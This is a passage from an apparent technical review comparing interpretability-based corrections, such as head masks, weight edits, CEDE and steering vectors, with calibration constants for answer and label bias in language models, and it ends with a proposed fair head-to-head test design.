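In the earlier version of *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) also tried multipliers smaller than 8, while still subtracting w_A once. The table shows the share of held-out ARC questions that GPT-2 Small then got right, for three vectors in layer 9.

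| Edited vector | How often the search flagged it | Multiplier 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 100% | 100.0 | 98.1 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| 2859 | 61.8% | 96.2 | 84.6 | 44.2 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| 788 | 50.0% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.1 | 19.2 |

With a multiplier of 2, the edit still subtracts the direction of A but corrects almost none of the answers when applied to the first two vectors. Most of the improvement at higher multipliers must therefore come from the added push toward another letter.

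These results also help separate the benefit of editing weights from that of finding the source. The edit worked best in vector 788, which the search flagged least often of the three. Before the edit, this vector mainly favoured common words such as "and" and "in". In GPT-2 XL, editing a vector flagged in 22.7% of cases gave the same score on held-out ARC questions (90.8%) as editing one flagged in 98%.

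The arithmetic suggests why. The model multiplies the edited vector by its coefficient m, so the edit adds about 8·m·|w_c|² to the logit of c, ignoring normalisation. This amount depends on how active the vector is, not on its original preference. Making the same edit to any feed-forward vector with a large coefficient might therefore give the same result. Testing this would require editing randomly chosen vectors that are equally active.

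Li and Gao also edited attention heads, two in each model. They swapped the attention that the last position of the prompt gave to A with the attention it gave to the right letter. This again requires the answer, so it can't be used on questions whose answer is unknown. Even with the answer, the swap mostly failed. The exception was head 12 in layer 18 of GPT-2 Medium, where the result depended on the task even though the template was fixed. The swap there corrected 90.7% of the held-out questions about names, 21.7% of those from ARC and 1.3% of those from CommonsenseQA. The other seven heads corrected at most about 2% of the held-out questions in any dataset.

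Changing the weights also affects prompts that have nothing to do with multiple choice. After the feed-forward edits, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 5% to 9% on WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Scores for summarising news articles fell by about 1.5 points. Li and Gao consider this damage tolerable, and it is modest. But an edit to the weights stays in place for every user, whereas an engineer can switch off a mask for prompts that aren't multiple choice.

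### One edit for several kinds of option symbol

*Option Symbol Matters* (Yang, Jian and Li, 2025) shows that a model's accuracy can change when the options keep their texts but get new symbols. Llama-2 7B answered 36.5% of MMLU questions correctly with A to D and 39.1% with x1 to x4, but only 25.5% with the Roman numerals i to iv, which is close to guessing. These results measure how much accuracy depends on the symbols, not whether the model favors one option within a set.

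They searched for the responsible heads with path patching, a form of activation patching. They copied one head's output at a time from a run with one set of symbols into a run with a different set, kept the other heads as they were, and measured how much the logit of the right answer changed. Most heads had little effect, and nearly all of the most important ones were between layers 15 and 25.

The two heads with the largest effects were head 31 of layer 18 and head 29 of layer 24. The first is also one of the eight heads that Zhou and colleagues masked in the same model, if both groups number heads the same way. The probability that either of the top two would be among those eight by chance is under 2%. Two groups with different search methods therefore seem to have found the same head, which is some of the better evidence that a particular head matters across studies.

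It is less clear that this head is simply biased. Yang and colleagues found that it attends mainly to the option symbols, and in their examples it attended most to the symbol that the model then chose. The head probably also helps convey the answer.

Their correction, called CEDE, changes the outputs of the 32 heads with the largest effects while the model runs. For each head they computed an average output a over 1,000 questions from MMLU and RACE, a test of reading comprehension, using all four kinds of symbol. They then replaced the head's output v on each question with

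v + s·(v − a),

where s is larger for heads with larger effects. The reasoning is that the average contains the bias, which is the same on every question, while the useful part of the output varies and averages out to nothing.

On that reasoning, however, CEDE does not remove the bias. The formula is equivalent to

new output − a = (1 + s)·(v − a),

so the average output remains a, and only the deviations from it grow. With the published settings, s averages 20 over the 32 heads, which means that the deviations become 21 times as large on average. The bias then matters less because the part that depends on the question has grown so much. This is close to the opposite of masking, which removes both parts.

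CEDE could also be fragile under a new prompt. Suppose a new template shifts a head's average output by a small amount d, but the engineer keeps the old average a. The formula then multiplies the shift by 1 + s, as if it were useful signal, so at s = 20 the head's average output moves by 21d. CEDE with a frozen average would work only if the average hardly changed or the change did not favour any option.

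Yang and colleagues compared CEDE with setting the same 32 heads to zero. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four kinds of symbol, calculated from their results, with the difference between the best and worst kind in brackets.

| Benchmark | Uncorrected | 32 heads set to zero | CEDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.7 (13.6) | 35.5 (6.3) | 37.9 (3.7) |
| RACE, middle school | 40.4 (23.5) | 41.0 (10.9) | 44.0 (11.9) |
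| RACE, high school | 34.7 (14.0) | 37.0 (10.6) | 37.5 (10.2) |

CEDE gave the highest average accuracy each time, but on RACE a plain mask reduced the dependence on symbols about as much as CEDE did. Much of CEDE's improvement came from the Roman numerals. With the other three kinds of symbol, it raised accuracy by only about one point on average.

One correction thus served several benchmarks and four kinds of symbol, which a list of constants for A, B, C and D could not do. But Yang and colleagues used questions from both MMLU and RACE to find the heads and compute the averages. They also tried different strengths on RACE with Roman numerals, the combination on which CEDE helped most. The results don't show how CEDE would do on a third benchmark.

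Part of the experiment comes close to a transfer test. The search for heads left out x1 to x4 because the model splits each of these symbols into two tokens. When Yang and colleagues set the 32 heads to zero, accuracy with x1 to x4 fell by 3.1 points on MMLU and 2.9 on middle-school RACE, and rose by 1.0 on high-school RACE. A mask found with other symbols therefore did more harm than good here. The uncorrected model was already most accurate with x1 to x4, so the mask also had less to correct. CEDE slightly raised accuracy with x1 to x4 on all three benchmarks, but its averages had included these symbols.

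CEDE also improved accuracy on MMLU with Roman numerals when the prompt included one demonstration, from 27.6% to 35.7%. Without a demonstration, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 35.9%. The paper doesn't say whether the averages were computed again for the prompt with a demonstration. If the old ones were kept, the correction still worked quite well after the prompt changed, and the worry about shifted averages would be less serious.

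### The same pathways for low and high numbers

People and language models both tend to move their estimates toward an irrelevant number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, asked whether low and high numbers act through the same parts of a model. They turned 100 questions with numerical answers into multiple-choice questions with nine options. Before each question, they put a sentence about a slot machine. The sentence included either a low or a high number that was also one of the options. In a control version, a string of X's replaced the number.

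A calibration constant applies a fixed penalty to a letter, so it could not correct this error. The favoured option depends on the number in the prompt, and Owusu and colleagues rotated the options so that the number appeared beside different letters. A single internal correction might work if one set of pathways carries the effect of every number.

They searched for edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. For each edge, they estimated how much it contributed to the difference m between the logit of the right option and that of the option containing the irrelevant number. To test a list of edges, they gave those edges the values from the control run and everything else the values from the run with the number. The score is the share of the difference between the two runs that this restores:

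(m with the listed edges restored − m with the number) / (m in the control run − m with the number).

In a hypothetical example, m is 3.0 in the control run and 1.0 in the run with the number. If restoring the listed edges raises m to 2.8, the score is 0.9.

Lists made with low numbers worked almost as well on high numbers, and vice versa. Averaged over lists of different lengths, the scores ranged from 0.933 to 0.981, within about 0.04 of the scores for lists made with the same kind of number. Random lists did much worse. The result held in all four models tested, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama-3.1. This is a clear success, but a limited one, because the test changed only the number and not the questions, options or wording.

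Lists transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. With the top 5% of edges and a low number, the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.917 with its own list but 0.291 with the instruction-tuned version's list. The instruction-tuned Llama model's score fell from 0.408 to 0.166 with the base model's list. With high numbers, lists often transferred between versions about as well as between low and high numbers. Owusu and colleagues conclude that engineers may need to recheck a correction after further training, even if the prompts stay the same.

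The overlap between the lists would not have predicted these failures. Low and high numbers shared 66% to 71% of their top 5% of edges, and base and instruction-tuned models shared 64% to 66%. From these percentages alone, one would have expected both kinds of transfer to work about equally well. The frequency counts of Zhou and colleagues have the same weakness.

With the best search method for each, lists of whole components also scored worse on average (0.60 to 0.71) than lists of edges (0.92 to 0.97). Masking a head cuts all its outgoing connections, including those unrelated to the error, so a correction that cuts only selected edges might do less damage.

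None of this is yet a usable correction. Owusu and colleagues kept the list of edges fixed but took the restored values from a new control run of each question, without the irrelevant number. An engineer who can do that run doesn't need to edit the model.

### Heads that copy false demonstrations

Models also copy mistakes from their demonstrations. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification prompts whose demonstrations had either all correct labels or consistently swapped ones. In a sentiment task, for example, swapping would label every positive review "negative" and every negative one "positive". With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones.

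The model calls positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. This is not an answer bias, because the model does not favour one label over the other. The study had already calibrated the outputs for each dataset, by comparing each label's probability with its median over that dataset, and the 28-point gap remained. A constant cannot close such a gap, because it leaves the ranking of the reviews unchanged.

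Halawi and colleagues traced the error to attention heads in the later layers. With swapped labels, zeroing all of GPT-J's heads after layer 16 raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.6%. With correct labels, it lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.5%, a difference within the margin of error. The corresponding feed-forward layers mattered much less. Removing the late heads did not help another model, GPT-NeoX.

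The error appeared at a similar layer in most tasks. In GPT-J, the results with correct and swapped labels diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. That made it plausible that one intervention could work on many tasks, and Halawi and colleagues searched the later layers for attention heads that could be causing the error. They looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier demonstrations, especially demonstrations of the same class as the new input, and make the model more likely to repeat those labels.

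Removing five such heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between right and false demonstrations by an average of 38.9% over 14 datasets, which would shrink a 28-point gap by about 11 points. Accuracy with right demonstrations hardly changed. The datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, news topics and question types, so their tasks and label words differed much more than the low and high numbers in the anchoring study.

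Whether this counts as transfer to new tasks depends on which data were used to choose the five heads. Halawi and colleagues illustrate such heads with a toy dataset, not one of the 14, in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. If they chose the heads using only this dataset, the mask was tested on 14 new tasks, and the experiment is a stronger test of transfer than the one with eight heads. If they used the 14 datasets in choosing the heads, the experiment shows only that one mask can work for many tasks.

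Even in the better case, the mask left more than half the gap in place. The average is also weak evidence about new templates. SST-2 appeared in 15 of them, but averaging over 14 datasets hides any differences in how well the mask worked in each template.

The gap also depended on the demonstrations. It was 15 points when the labels were random and 12 points when half were right and half swapped. A mask chosen for fully swapped labels might help in these cases too, since the same late heads would be copying. But most real users' prompts contain few or no false labels, so the mask would have little to correct there, though it would do almost no harm.

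### What each study kept fixed

In the table, "found on" refers to the data used to choose the components and fit the edit. A study that tested two edits has a row for each.

| Study | Bias or error | Components and edit | Found on | Tested on | Result | Frozen across settings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | GPT-2 prefers A | Feed-forward vectors, with a push toward the right letter added | 90% of the questions in five datasets | The other 10% | GPT-2 Small rose from 0% to 100% on questions it had wrongly answered with A | The choice of vector; apparently not the added letter |
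| Li and Gao | GPT-2 prefers A | Eight heads, with attention to A and to the right letter swapped | The same 90% | The other 10% | Best head corrected 90.7% on one task and 1.3% on another | The choice of head; the swap needs each answer |
| Yang and colleagues | Accuracy depends on the option symbols | 32 heads, with deviations from their average output enlarged | MMLU and RACE | MMLU and RACE | Difference between symbols on MMLU fell from 13.6 to 3.7 points | Heads and averages, but both benchmarks helped to fit them |
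| Yang and colleagues | Accuracy depends on the option symbols | The same 32 heads, set to zero | MMLU and RACE, without x1 to x4 | MMLU and RACE, including x1 to x4 | Accuracy with x1 to x4 changed by −3.1, −2.9 and +1.0 points | The heads, when moved to x1 to x4 |
| Owusu and colleagues | An irrelevant number attracts the answer | Edges, restored to their values without the number | 100 questions with a low or a high number | The same questions with the other number, or another version of the model | Within about 0.04 for the other number; from 0.917 to 0.291 in one change of model version | The list of edges; the values were new for each question |
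| Halawi and colleagues | The model copies false labels from demonstrations | Five heads, removed | Perhaps a toy dataset alone | 14 other datasets | Accuracy gap 38.9% smaller, with negligible cost when the labels were right | The same five heads throughout |

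## Why might a component that matters in one prompt not matter in another?

One of Li and Gao's head edits in GPT-2 worked well on one task and hardly at all on another, although both tasks used the same template. Research on other behaviours of language models suggests four possible reasons for such failures. The component may have no role outside the prompts where researchers found it, or the score used to select it may depend on the prompt. The same intervention may also affect different inputs differently, and other components may compensate for the component's removal. Little of this research is about answer bias, and some of these problems are probably less serious for answer bias than for the behaviours studied.

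### Important heads without a portable role

Researchers often conclude that an attention head does a particular job because it passes several tests on one kind of prompt. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ranks the usual tests by the strength of evidence they provide and adds a harder one above them.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Setting the head's output to zero makes the model worse at the task |
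| Readability | A simple linear classifier can tell from the head's output what the prompt asks for |
| Repair | Restoring the head's normal output in the same prompt undoes the damage |
| Transfer | Copying the head's output into another prompt makes the model carry out the first prompt's computation there |

Quirke studied versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five kinds of short question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. About eight of the 15 combinations of model and task received the full transfer test. Many heads passed the first three tests, but none clearly passed the fourth.

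Qwen's results on clock-time questions show how a component can matter in one prompt but not in another. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cut its probability to about 15% of the original. The most important of the five was head 0 in the first layer. Restoring its normal output over the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it.

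Quirke then copied this head's output from a prompt that asked for a time some hours later into one that asked for a time some hours earlier. If the head carried the instruction to add, the answer to the first prompt should have become more probable. Its log-probability rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as probable. But the rise was even larger, at 1.338, in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation and there was no new operation to carry over. Impossible answers became more probable too. The copied output therefore carried something general about the first prompt, not the operation of adding. This may be partly because a head in the first layer reads the words before any other layer has processed them.

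In other cases, copying a head's output had almost no effect. Two heads in Llama almost fully repaired their own removal on questions about the largest or smallest number. Copying their output between opposite questions lowered the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 0.21 and 0.02 and never changed the model's top answer.

Quirke leaves open the possibility that these models have portable states. Each kind of question had only 25 examples in a fixed template, and the head-transfer results lack formal confidence intervals. A related technique, which adds a vector known to represent a task, raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Some of the failures may therefore show only that an explicit instruction is hard to override.

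Quirke also lists the five most selective heads for each kind of question, and no head appears on two lists for the same model. This follows from the ranking method, so it is not evidence against recurring components. A head's score is the damage that removing it does to one kind of question minus the largest damage it does to any other kind, so a head can have a positive score for only one kind. A head that mattered equally for every kind would score zero and would not make any of the lists.

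Transferring a computation to a new prompt also requires much more than removing a bias does. Suppose a feed-forward vector adds 0.8 toward the letter A in every prompt. Copying its output from one prompt to another would change nothing, because the two outputs are identical, so the vector would fail the transfer test. But a mask fitted on the first prompt would still remove the full 0.8 in the second. A mask works if the same components keep producing the bias and the rest of the network stays roughly neutral, even if those components' output would make no sense in another prompt.

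This is a good reason to expect answer bias to transfer more easily than arithmetic, but it does not establish that the same components keep producing the bias when the prompt changes. Quirke's results are a reason not to infer this from tests on a single kind of prompt, even if a head passes many of them.

### Scores that depend on the prompt

A search could also return different heads for different prompts because its score depends on the prompt. Alam examined this possibility in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, the study of unfair choices between social groups, which audits DiffHeads, a published method that prompts a model with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. A response counts as unfair if the model picks a group and fair if it declines to. DiffHeads scores each head by how strongly it pushes the stream in a reference direction computed from the response.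 It then masks the heads that rank highly on unfair responses but not on fair ones.

At first the scores seemed to reflect response length. Unfair responses tend to be short, and in Qwen a map of heads based on fairness had a correlation of −0.95 with one based only on length. Alam tested this by posing the same 60 questions with four prompts, which asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, a long explanation or one short sentence. The ten selected heads were the same for all four prompts.

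The explanation failed. Among the one-sentence responses, length accounted for only 1% of the variation in the heads' score. Across all four prompts, the choice of prompt accounted for 64% of the variation, compared with 43% for length and 27% for the fairness label. The prompts differed in wording, placement of the instruction and form of the response, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

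The 64% measures how the score of ten fixed heads varied, not how the ranking of all heads changed. If a new prompt raised every head's score by the same proportion, a search would still pick the same heads. Better evidence that the lists are fragile is that they change with how the method is interpreted. Its published description does not specify how to compute the reference direction, and Alam tried two readings, one using the final layer and one using each head's own layer. The resulting lists had only two of ten heads in common.

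Alam then masked each list and tested the models on 80 new questions.

| Model | Reference direction | Unfair before | Unfair after | Responses that became fair | Responses that became unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen | head's own layer | 76.2% | 87.3% | 0 | 8 |
| Llama | head's own layer | 70.8% | 79.5% | 3 | 11 |
| Llama | final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | excluded | excluded |

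Alam excluded the last row, despite its apparent success, because the masking had broken the model's output. In that row, 25 of the 80 responses were impossible to classify, many more than in the other rows. None of the three usable lists reduced unfairness, and one clearly increased it.

The test was sensitive enough to detect an effect. When Alam instead masked heads that ranked highly on fair responses, using the lists selected first, 21 responses across the two models changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way. With lists from the alternative readings, 24 changed from fair to unfair and one changed the other way.

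Social bias is a different problem from answer bias, and Alam notes that it has only the word "bias" in common with the label bias studied by Zhou and colleagues. Their search does not score generated responses, so neither response length nor a judge's verdict can distort the result. The result can still depend on the prompt in other ways, since they run the search on one prompt at a time.

In tests of answer bias, a failure like the broken output in Llama could look like a perfect correction to anyone who measured only RStd. If a mask destroyed the model's ability to answer and left it guessing at random, the model would be about equally accurate for every letter, so its RStd would be close to zero.

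### The same intervention can affect inputs differently

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the residual stream to encourage some behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested such vectors on 40 datasets of two-option questions. For each question, they recorded the residual stream at the answer letter, once with the desired answer and once with the other, and averaged the differences across questions to get the steering vector v. They added λ·v to a middle layer, with λ between −1.5 and 1.5, and measured how quickly the logit of the desired answer rose relative to that of the other answer as λ increased.

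The vector's effect varied greatly between questions in the same dataset. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

Part of the variation came from the option letters. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter marked the desired answer, so that the average would not include a simple difference between A and B. Some datasets were still easier to steer when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering toward "Yes" tended to work better, though this also depended on the dataset.

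Steering can then create an answer bias. Suppose a vector with λ = 1 raises the log-odds of the desired answer by 2.0 when that answer is B, but by only 0.5 when it is A. The vector adds an average of 1.25 toward the desired answer, plus 0.75 toward B regardless of which answer is desired.

Tan and colleagues write that calibration cannot fix this, because a constant shifts the log-odds equally at every λ and leaves the slope unchanged. That is right if the engineer wants to vary λ. But if λ stays at 1, the engineer could subtract 0.75 from the logit of B, which would cancel the average lean toward B but not the variation between questions.

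The same study offers some encouragement about new prompts. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and compared two vectors, one taken from the original prompts and one computed anew with the changed ones. Their measure is

relative effect = (effect of the old vector in the new setting) / (effect of a new vector in the new setting).

Steering vectors fitted on the original prompts often worked reasonably well on changed prompts, but for several behaviours a reasonable change of prompt made them fail. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama-2 7B and 0.69 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. These correlations show only that the order of the behaviours stayed similar, and the effects were weaker on average with the changed prompts. Masks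 for answer bias have not yet been tested with this kind of comparison between frozen and re-fitted corrections.

The vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. If this also holds for bias corrections, they would transfer best where the bias has hardly changed. Frozen constants would work well in those cases too, so a mask would have little advantage over them.

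Later work points to disagreement between examples as a cause of unreliable steering. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. Every type had the desired effect on average, but the vectors often pointed in different directions, and many individual inputs moved the wrong way. Steering worked better when the differences averaged to make a vector were more alike. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) again found that this similarity predicts success, as does a clear separation between the model's internal states for the two kinds of answer.

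If a component's output is the same on every prompt, masking it subtracts a fixed vector from the residual stream, which is a form of steering. The results on steering suggest that removing this component could still affect some questions more than others, because later layers process the changed stream differently from one question to another. It is unclear how large this effect would be for a mask, since a steering vector made to change a model's personality or honesty may disturb later layers far more than removing one head's output does.

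### Other components can compensate

Later parts of a model can make up for a disabled one. McGrath and colleagues observed this even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so these models had not learned to compensate by training with missing parts.

The standard example is a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, three heads do much of the copying of the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the 2.57-logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads make up most of the difference. Removing the backups along with the three main heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

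Backups are difficult to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement taken one component at a time on the intact model. They measured how much more each head mattered after the three main heads were removed. In a random pair of one backup and one other head, this method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance.

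The search used by Zhou and colleagues could miss dormant backups. They compare thresholds by running the model with the candidate mask in place, which accounts for any compensation under the source prompt. But they apply their three tests to the intact model, where a dormant backup adds no bias, so the search would not add it to the mask. An engineer could look for such backups by searching again with the first mask switched on.

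The parts that compensate for a removed component can also differ between prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed a head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where compensation was greatest. For each token, they recorded the ten neurons in the last feed-forward layer that compensated most. The most frequent neuron was in the top ten for only 16% of these tokens. They concluded that compensation is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

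In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that the compensating parts are already active before a component is removed. They say these "counterweights" work against the component, and that their opposition fades when it is gone.

They tested this in four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these neurons gradually and measured how much each later part r contributed to the verdict. Their proposed law is a straight line:

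contribution of r = own + γ·λ.

Here λ is 1 when the main neuron has its normal value, 0 when it does not distinguish true from false, and −1 when it has the value it would take for the opposite statement. A counterweight has a negative γ. Of the 81 later parts they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well.

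Ahmad and colleagues make a good case for this one task, but they chose the later parts for having weights that favour or suppress words related to truth. Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text, where compensation may be less regular.

Whether a component is a counterweight or a backup matters a lot for a frozen mask. Suppose a counterweight always cancels a quarter of the log-odds toward "positive" that a biased head adds.

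| Setting | Biased head | Counterweight | Other components | Total bias | Left after masking the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Target | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Masking the head also stops the counterweight from opposing it, so the mask leaves the same 0.4 in both settings. A constant fitted in the source setting would leave 0.9 in the target. This kind of compensation makes the head look less important than it is, but the mask still transfers.

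If the counterweight is replaced with a dormant backup that supplies three quarters of the head's push whenever the head is missing, the total bias is 1.2 in the source setting and 2.4 in the target. The mask leaves a bias of 1.0 in the source and 1.9 in the target. The frozen constant leaves 1.2 in the target, so the mask would be the worse choice there.

Biased heads may not have backups of this kind. The known examples mostly involve useful tasks, such as copying the right name, and training probably does less to preserve a bias. The eight-head mask also raised accuracy on film reviews by seven points, so compensation can't have cancelled its effect there. But copying the label of the last demonstration is quite similar to copying a name, so if one head that does this is removed, a later head might well be able to take over.

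It would also be risky to assume that counterweights respond to a bias mask in the orderly way that Ahmad and colleagues describe. If a neuron has the value a on a true statement and a′ on its false twin, setting it to zero corresponds to

λ = (a + a′) / (a′ − a).

If a component's value is 3 on the true statement and −3 on the false one, λ is 0, and the mask removes exactly the information about truth. If the values are 3 and 1, λ is −2, so the mask changes the component more than swapping in the value from the false statement would. The components that a bias search selects hardly vary between inputs, so their values might be 2.1 and 1.9. λ would then be −20, which is outside the range of −1 to 1 where the straight line is reliable.

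## What would a fair head-to-head test look like?

No one seems to have fitted a mask and a set of calibration constants on the same prompts, frozen both, and compared them on the same new prompts. The experiment needs only open models and public datasets, but several design choices could favor one method. One is the measure of bias, because two very different corrections can get the same score.

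### Why one bias score is not enough

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, split a common measure of letter bias into two parts. They ask every four-option question in four cyclic orders, as PriDe does, so that each answer text appears once beside each letter. A question "flips" if the model does not choose the same text all four times, and the flip rate is the share of questions that flip. In one example, the small model Phi-3-mini had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A in all four orders, although A stood for heat, electrical, solar and light energy in turn, so the question flipped.

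The second part, the positional skew, measures where the changing answers land. It is the standard deviation, across letters, of each letter's share of the answers to flipping questions. The same calculation over all questions gives the pooled standard deviation (pooled SD), which measures how unevenly the model chooses letters overall. Ok and colleagues prove that

pooled SD = flip rate × positional skew.

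To see why, suppose there are K letters and the flip rate is F. If the model sticks with one text, that text passes through every letter once, so the question adds equally to every letter's share. Only flipping questions can make the shares uneven. If g(r) is the share of their answers that fall on letter r, the share of all answers on r is

f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r),

and subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

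f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K).

Each letter's deviation from an even share is therefore F times its deviation among the flipping questions, and the same holds for the standard deviations.

Here are two invented models that each answer ten questions in four orders, which makes 40 answers.

| | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers A, B, C, D on stable questions | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
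| Answers A, B, C, D on flipping questions | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 14, 6, 6, 6 |
| All answers | 16, 8, 8, 8 | 16, 8, 8, 8 |
| Positional skew | 0.217 | 0.108 |
| Pooled SD | 0.087 | 0.087 |

Both models choose A 40% of the time, but the second changes its answer on twice as many questions and leans half as strongly when it does.

RStd has a similar structure if the experimenters compute it over these balanced orderings. If a question never flips, the model gets it right in every ordering or wrong in every ordering, so only questions that flip can make accuracy differ between letters. Balanced RStd therefore equals the flip rate times the standard deviation, across letters, of accuracy on the questions that flip.

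Ok and colleagues studied 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. They compared PriDe with the reversal product, a method that runs each question with its options in the given order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities of each option text, and picks the text with the largest product. The table shows averages over the benchmarks with more than two options. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters when all correct answers are placed at that letter, and it was 16.7 points without correction.

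| | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then reversal product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log flip rate | 0.00 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Change in log skew | −0.38 | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| Accuracy gap, in points | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Change in accuracy, in points | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every order, in points | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

A change of −0.54 in the log is a fall of about 42%, and −0.38 is a fall of about 32%. PriDe reduced the lean of the changing answers and left the flip rate unchanged, while the reversal product mostly reduced the flip rate. Both lowered balanced RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 percentage points, so that score alone would not distinguish them.

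Ok and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy beside the flip rate and the skew, because fewer flips do not always mean better answers. On about two in five of the questions where the answer stopped flipping under the reversal product, the model settled on a wrong option.

The flip rate would also detect a model that a mask has reduced to random guessing, which RStd would not. Such a model would choose the same text in all four orders with probability 4 × (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 64, so its flip rate would be about 98%.

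Ok and colleagues tested only corrections at the output, so it is unclear which factor a mask would change. If the masked components add the same bias on every question, masking them is nearly the same as subtracting a constant and should mainly lower the skew, as PriDe does. If a mask also cut the flip rate, it would do something PriDe did not do in these tests.

The identity depends on balanced orderings. When Ok and colleagues used random sets of four orderings instead, the product of the two factors typically differed from the pooled SD by about a sixth. The experimenters should also read answers from the letter probabilities rather than from sampled text, because for two of three closed models, repeating the same question changed the answer about as often as reordering the options did.

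These orderings cannot distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position, so the experimenters also need runs with scrambled letters. Classes such as "positive" and "negative" often have no order to change, and for those they can use Reif and Schwartz's bias score.

### Which corrections to compare

A fair test would run all of these in every target setting:

| Correction | Fitted on | Purpose |
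|---|---|---|
| None | – | shows how much bias there is to remove |
| Frozen constants | source | tests whether constants transfer |
| Frozen mask | source | tests whether a mask transfers |
| Re-fitted constants | target | shows what constants can do there |
| Re-fitted mask | target | shows what a mask can do there |
| Constants with shuffled labels | source | tests whether each label needs its own constant |
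| Random heads from the same layers | – | tests whether the choice of heads matters |
| Constants chosen for the highest accuracy | target, with many labelled examples | gives a ceiling for constants |

A fair test would mainly compare frozen internal corrections with frozen calibration constants, and re-fitted corrections with re-fitted constants. Published figures for the eight-head mask only allow a comparison between a frozen mask and re-fitted constants, so any difference could come from the method, the re-fitting, or both.

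Both methods should get the same examples and labels. The search of Zhou and colleagues uses 20 labelled examples per class, which means 40 film reviews or 80 four-option questions. Contextual calibration doesn't use such examples, but other kinds of calibration can. For instance, experimenters can use the labels to weight the classes equally in batch calibration, so that it no longer corrects for an uneven mix of reviews as if it were a bias. If a mask consists of heads that recur across five prompts, the calibration constants should be averages over the same five prompts.

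The mask also has an advantage in tuning, because its search tries many thresholds and keeps the best combination. A fair test could also tune the strength of the constants. When Ok and colleagues halved PriDe's constants (on the log scale), accuracy still rose by 0.40 points, compared with 0.47 at full strength. Weaker constants do less harm when they are wrong, so half-strength constants might work better in new settings.

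The test should include batch calibration because it may be the strongest simple competitor. In the same experiments, it lowered the log skew by 0.50, more than PriDe did. Ok and colleagues estimated its prior on a separate 5% of the questions, so an engineer could hold that prior fixed like any other constant.

The experimenters shuffle the labels by keeping the same fitted constants but assigning them to different labels, for example giving A's constant to C. Ok and colleagues tried this within single benchmarks. The correctly assigned constants lowered the log skew by 0.45 and raised accuracy by 0.5 points, while the shuffled ones raised the log skew by 0.30 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. If frozen constants did no better than shuffled ones in a new setting, nothing specific to the labels would have carried over.

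The corresponding control for the mask is to mask random heads, and one random set is not enough. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam drew ten random sets from the matching layers, and their effects differed widely. Even ten may be too few for a firm claim, because a chosen mask that was no better than random would still have a 1 in 11 chance of beating them all. With 19 sets, that chance falls to 1 in 20, the usual 5% standard.

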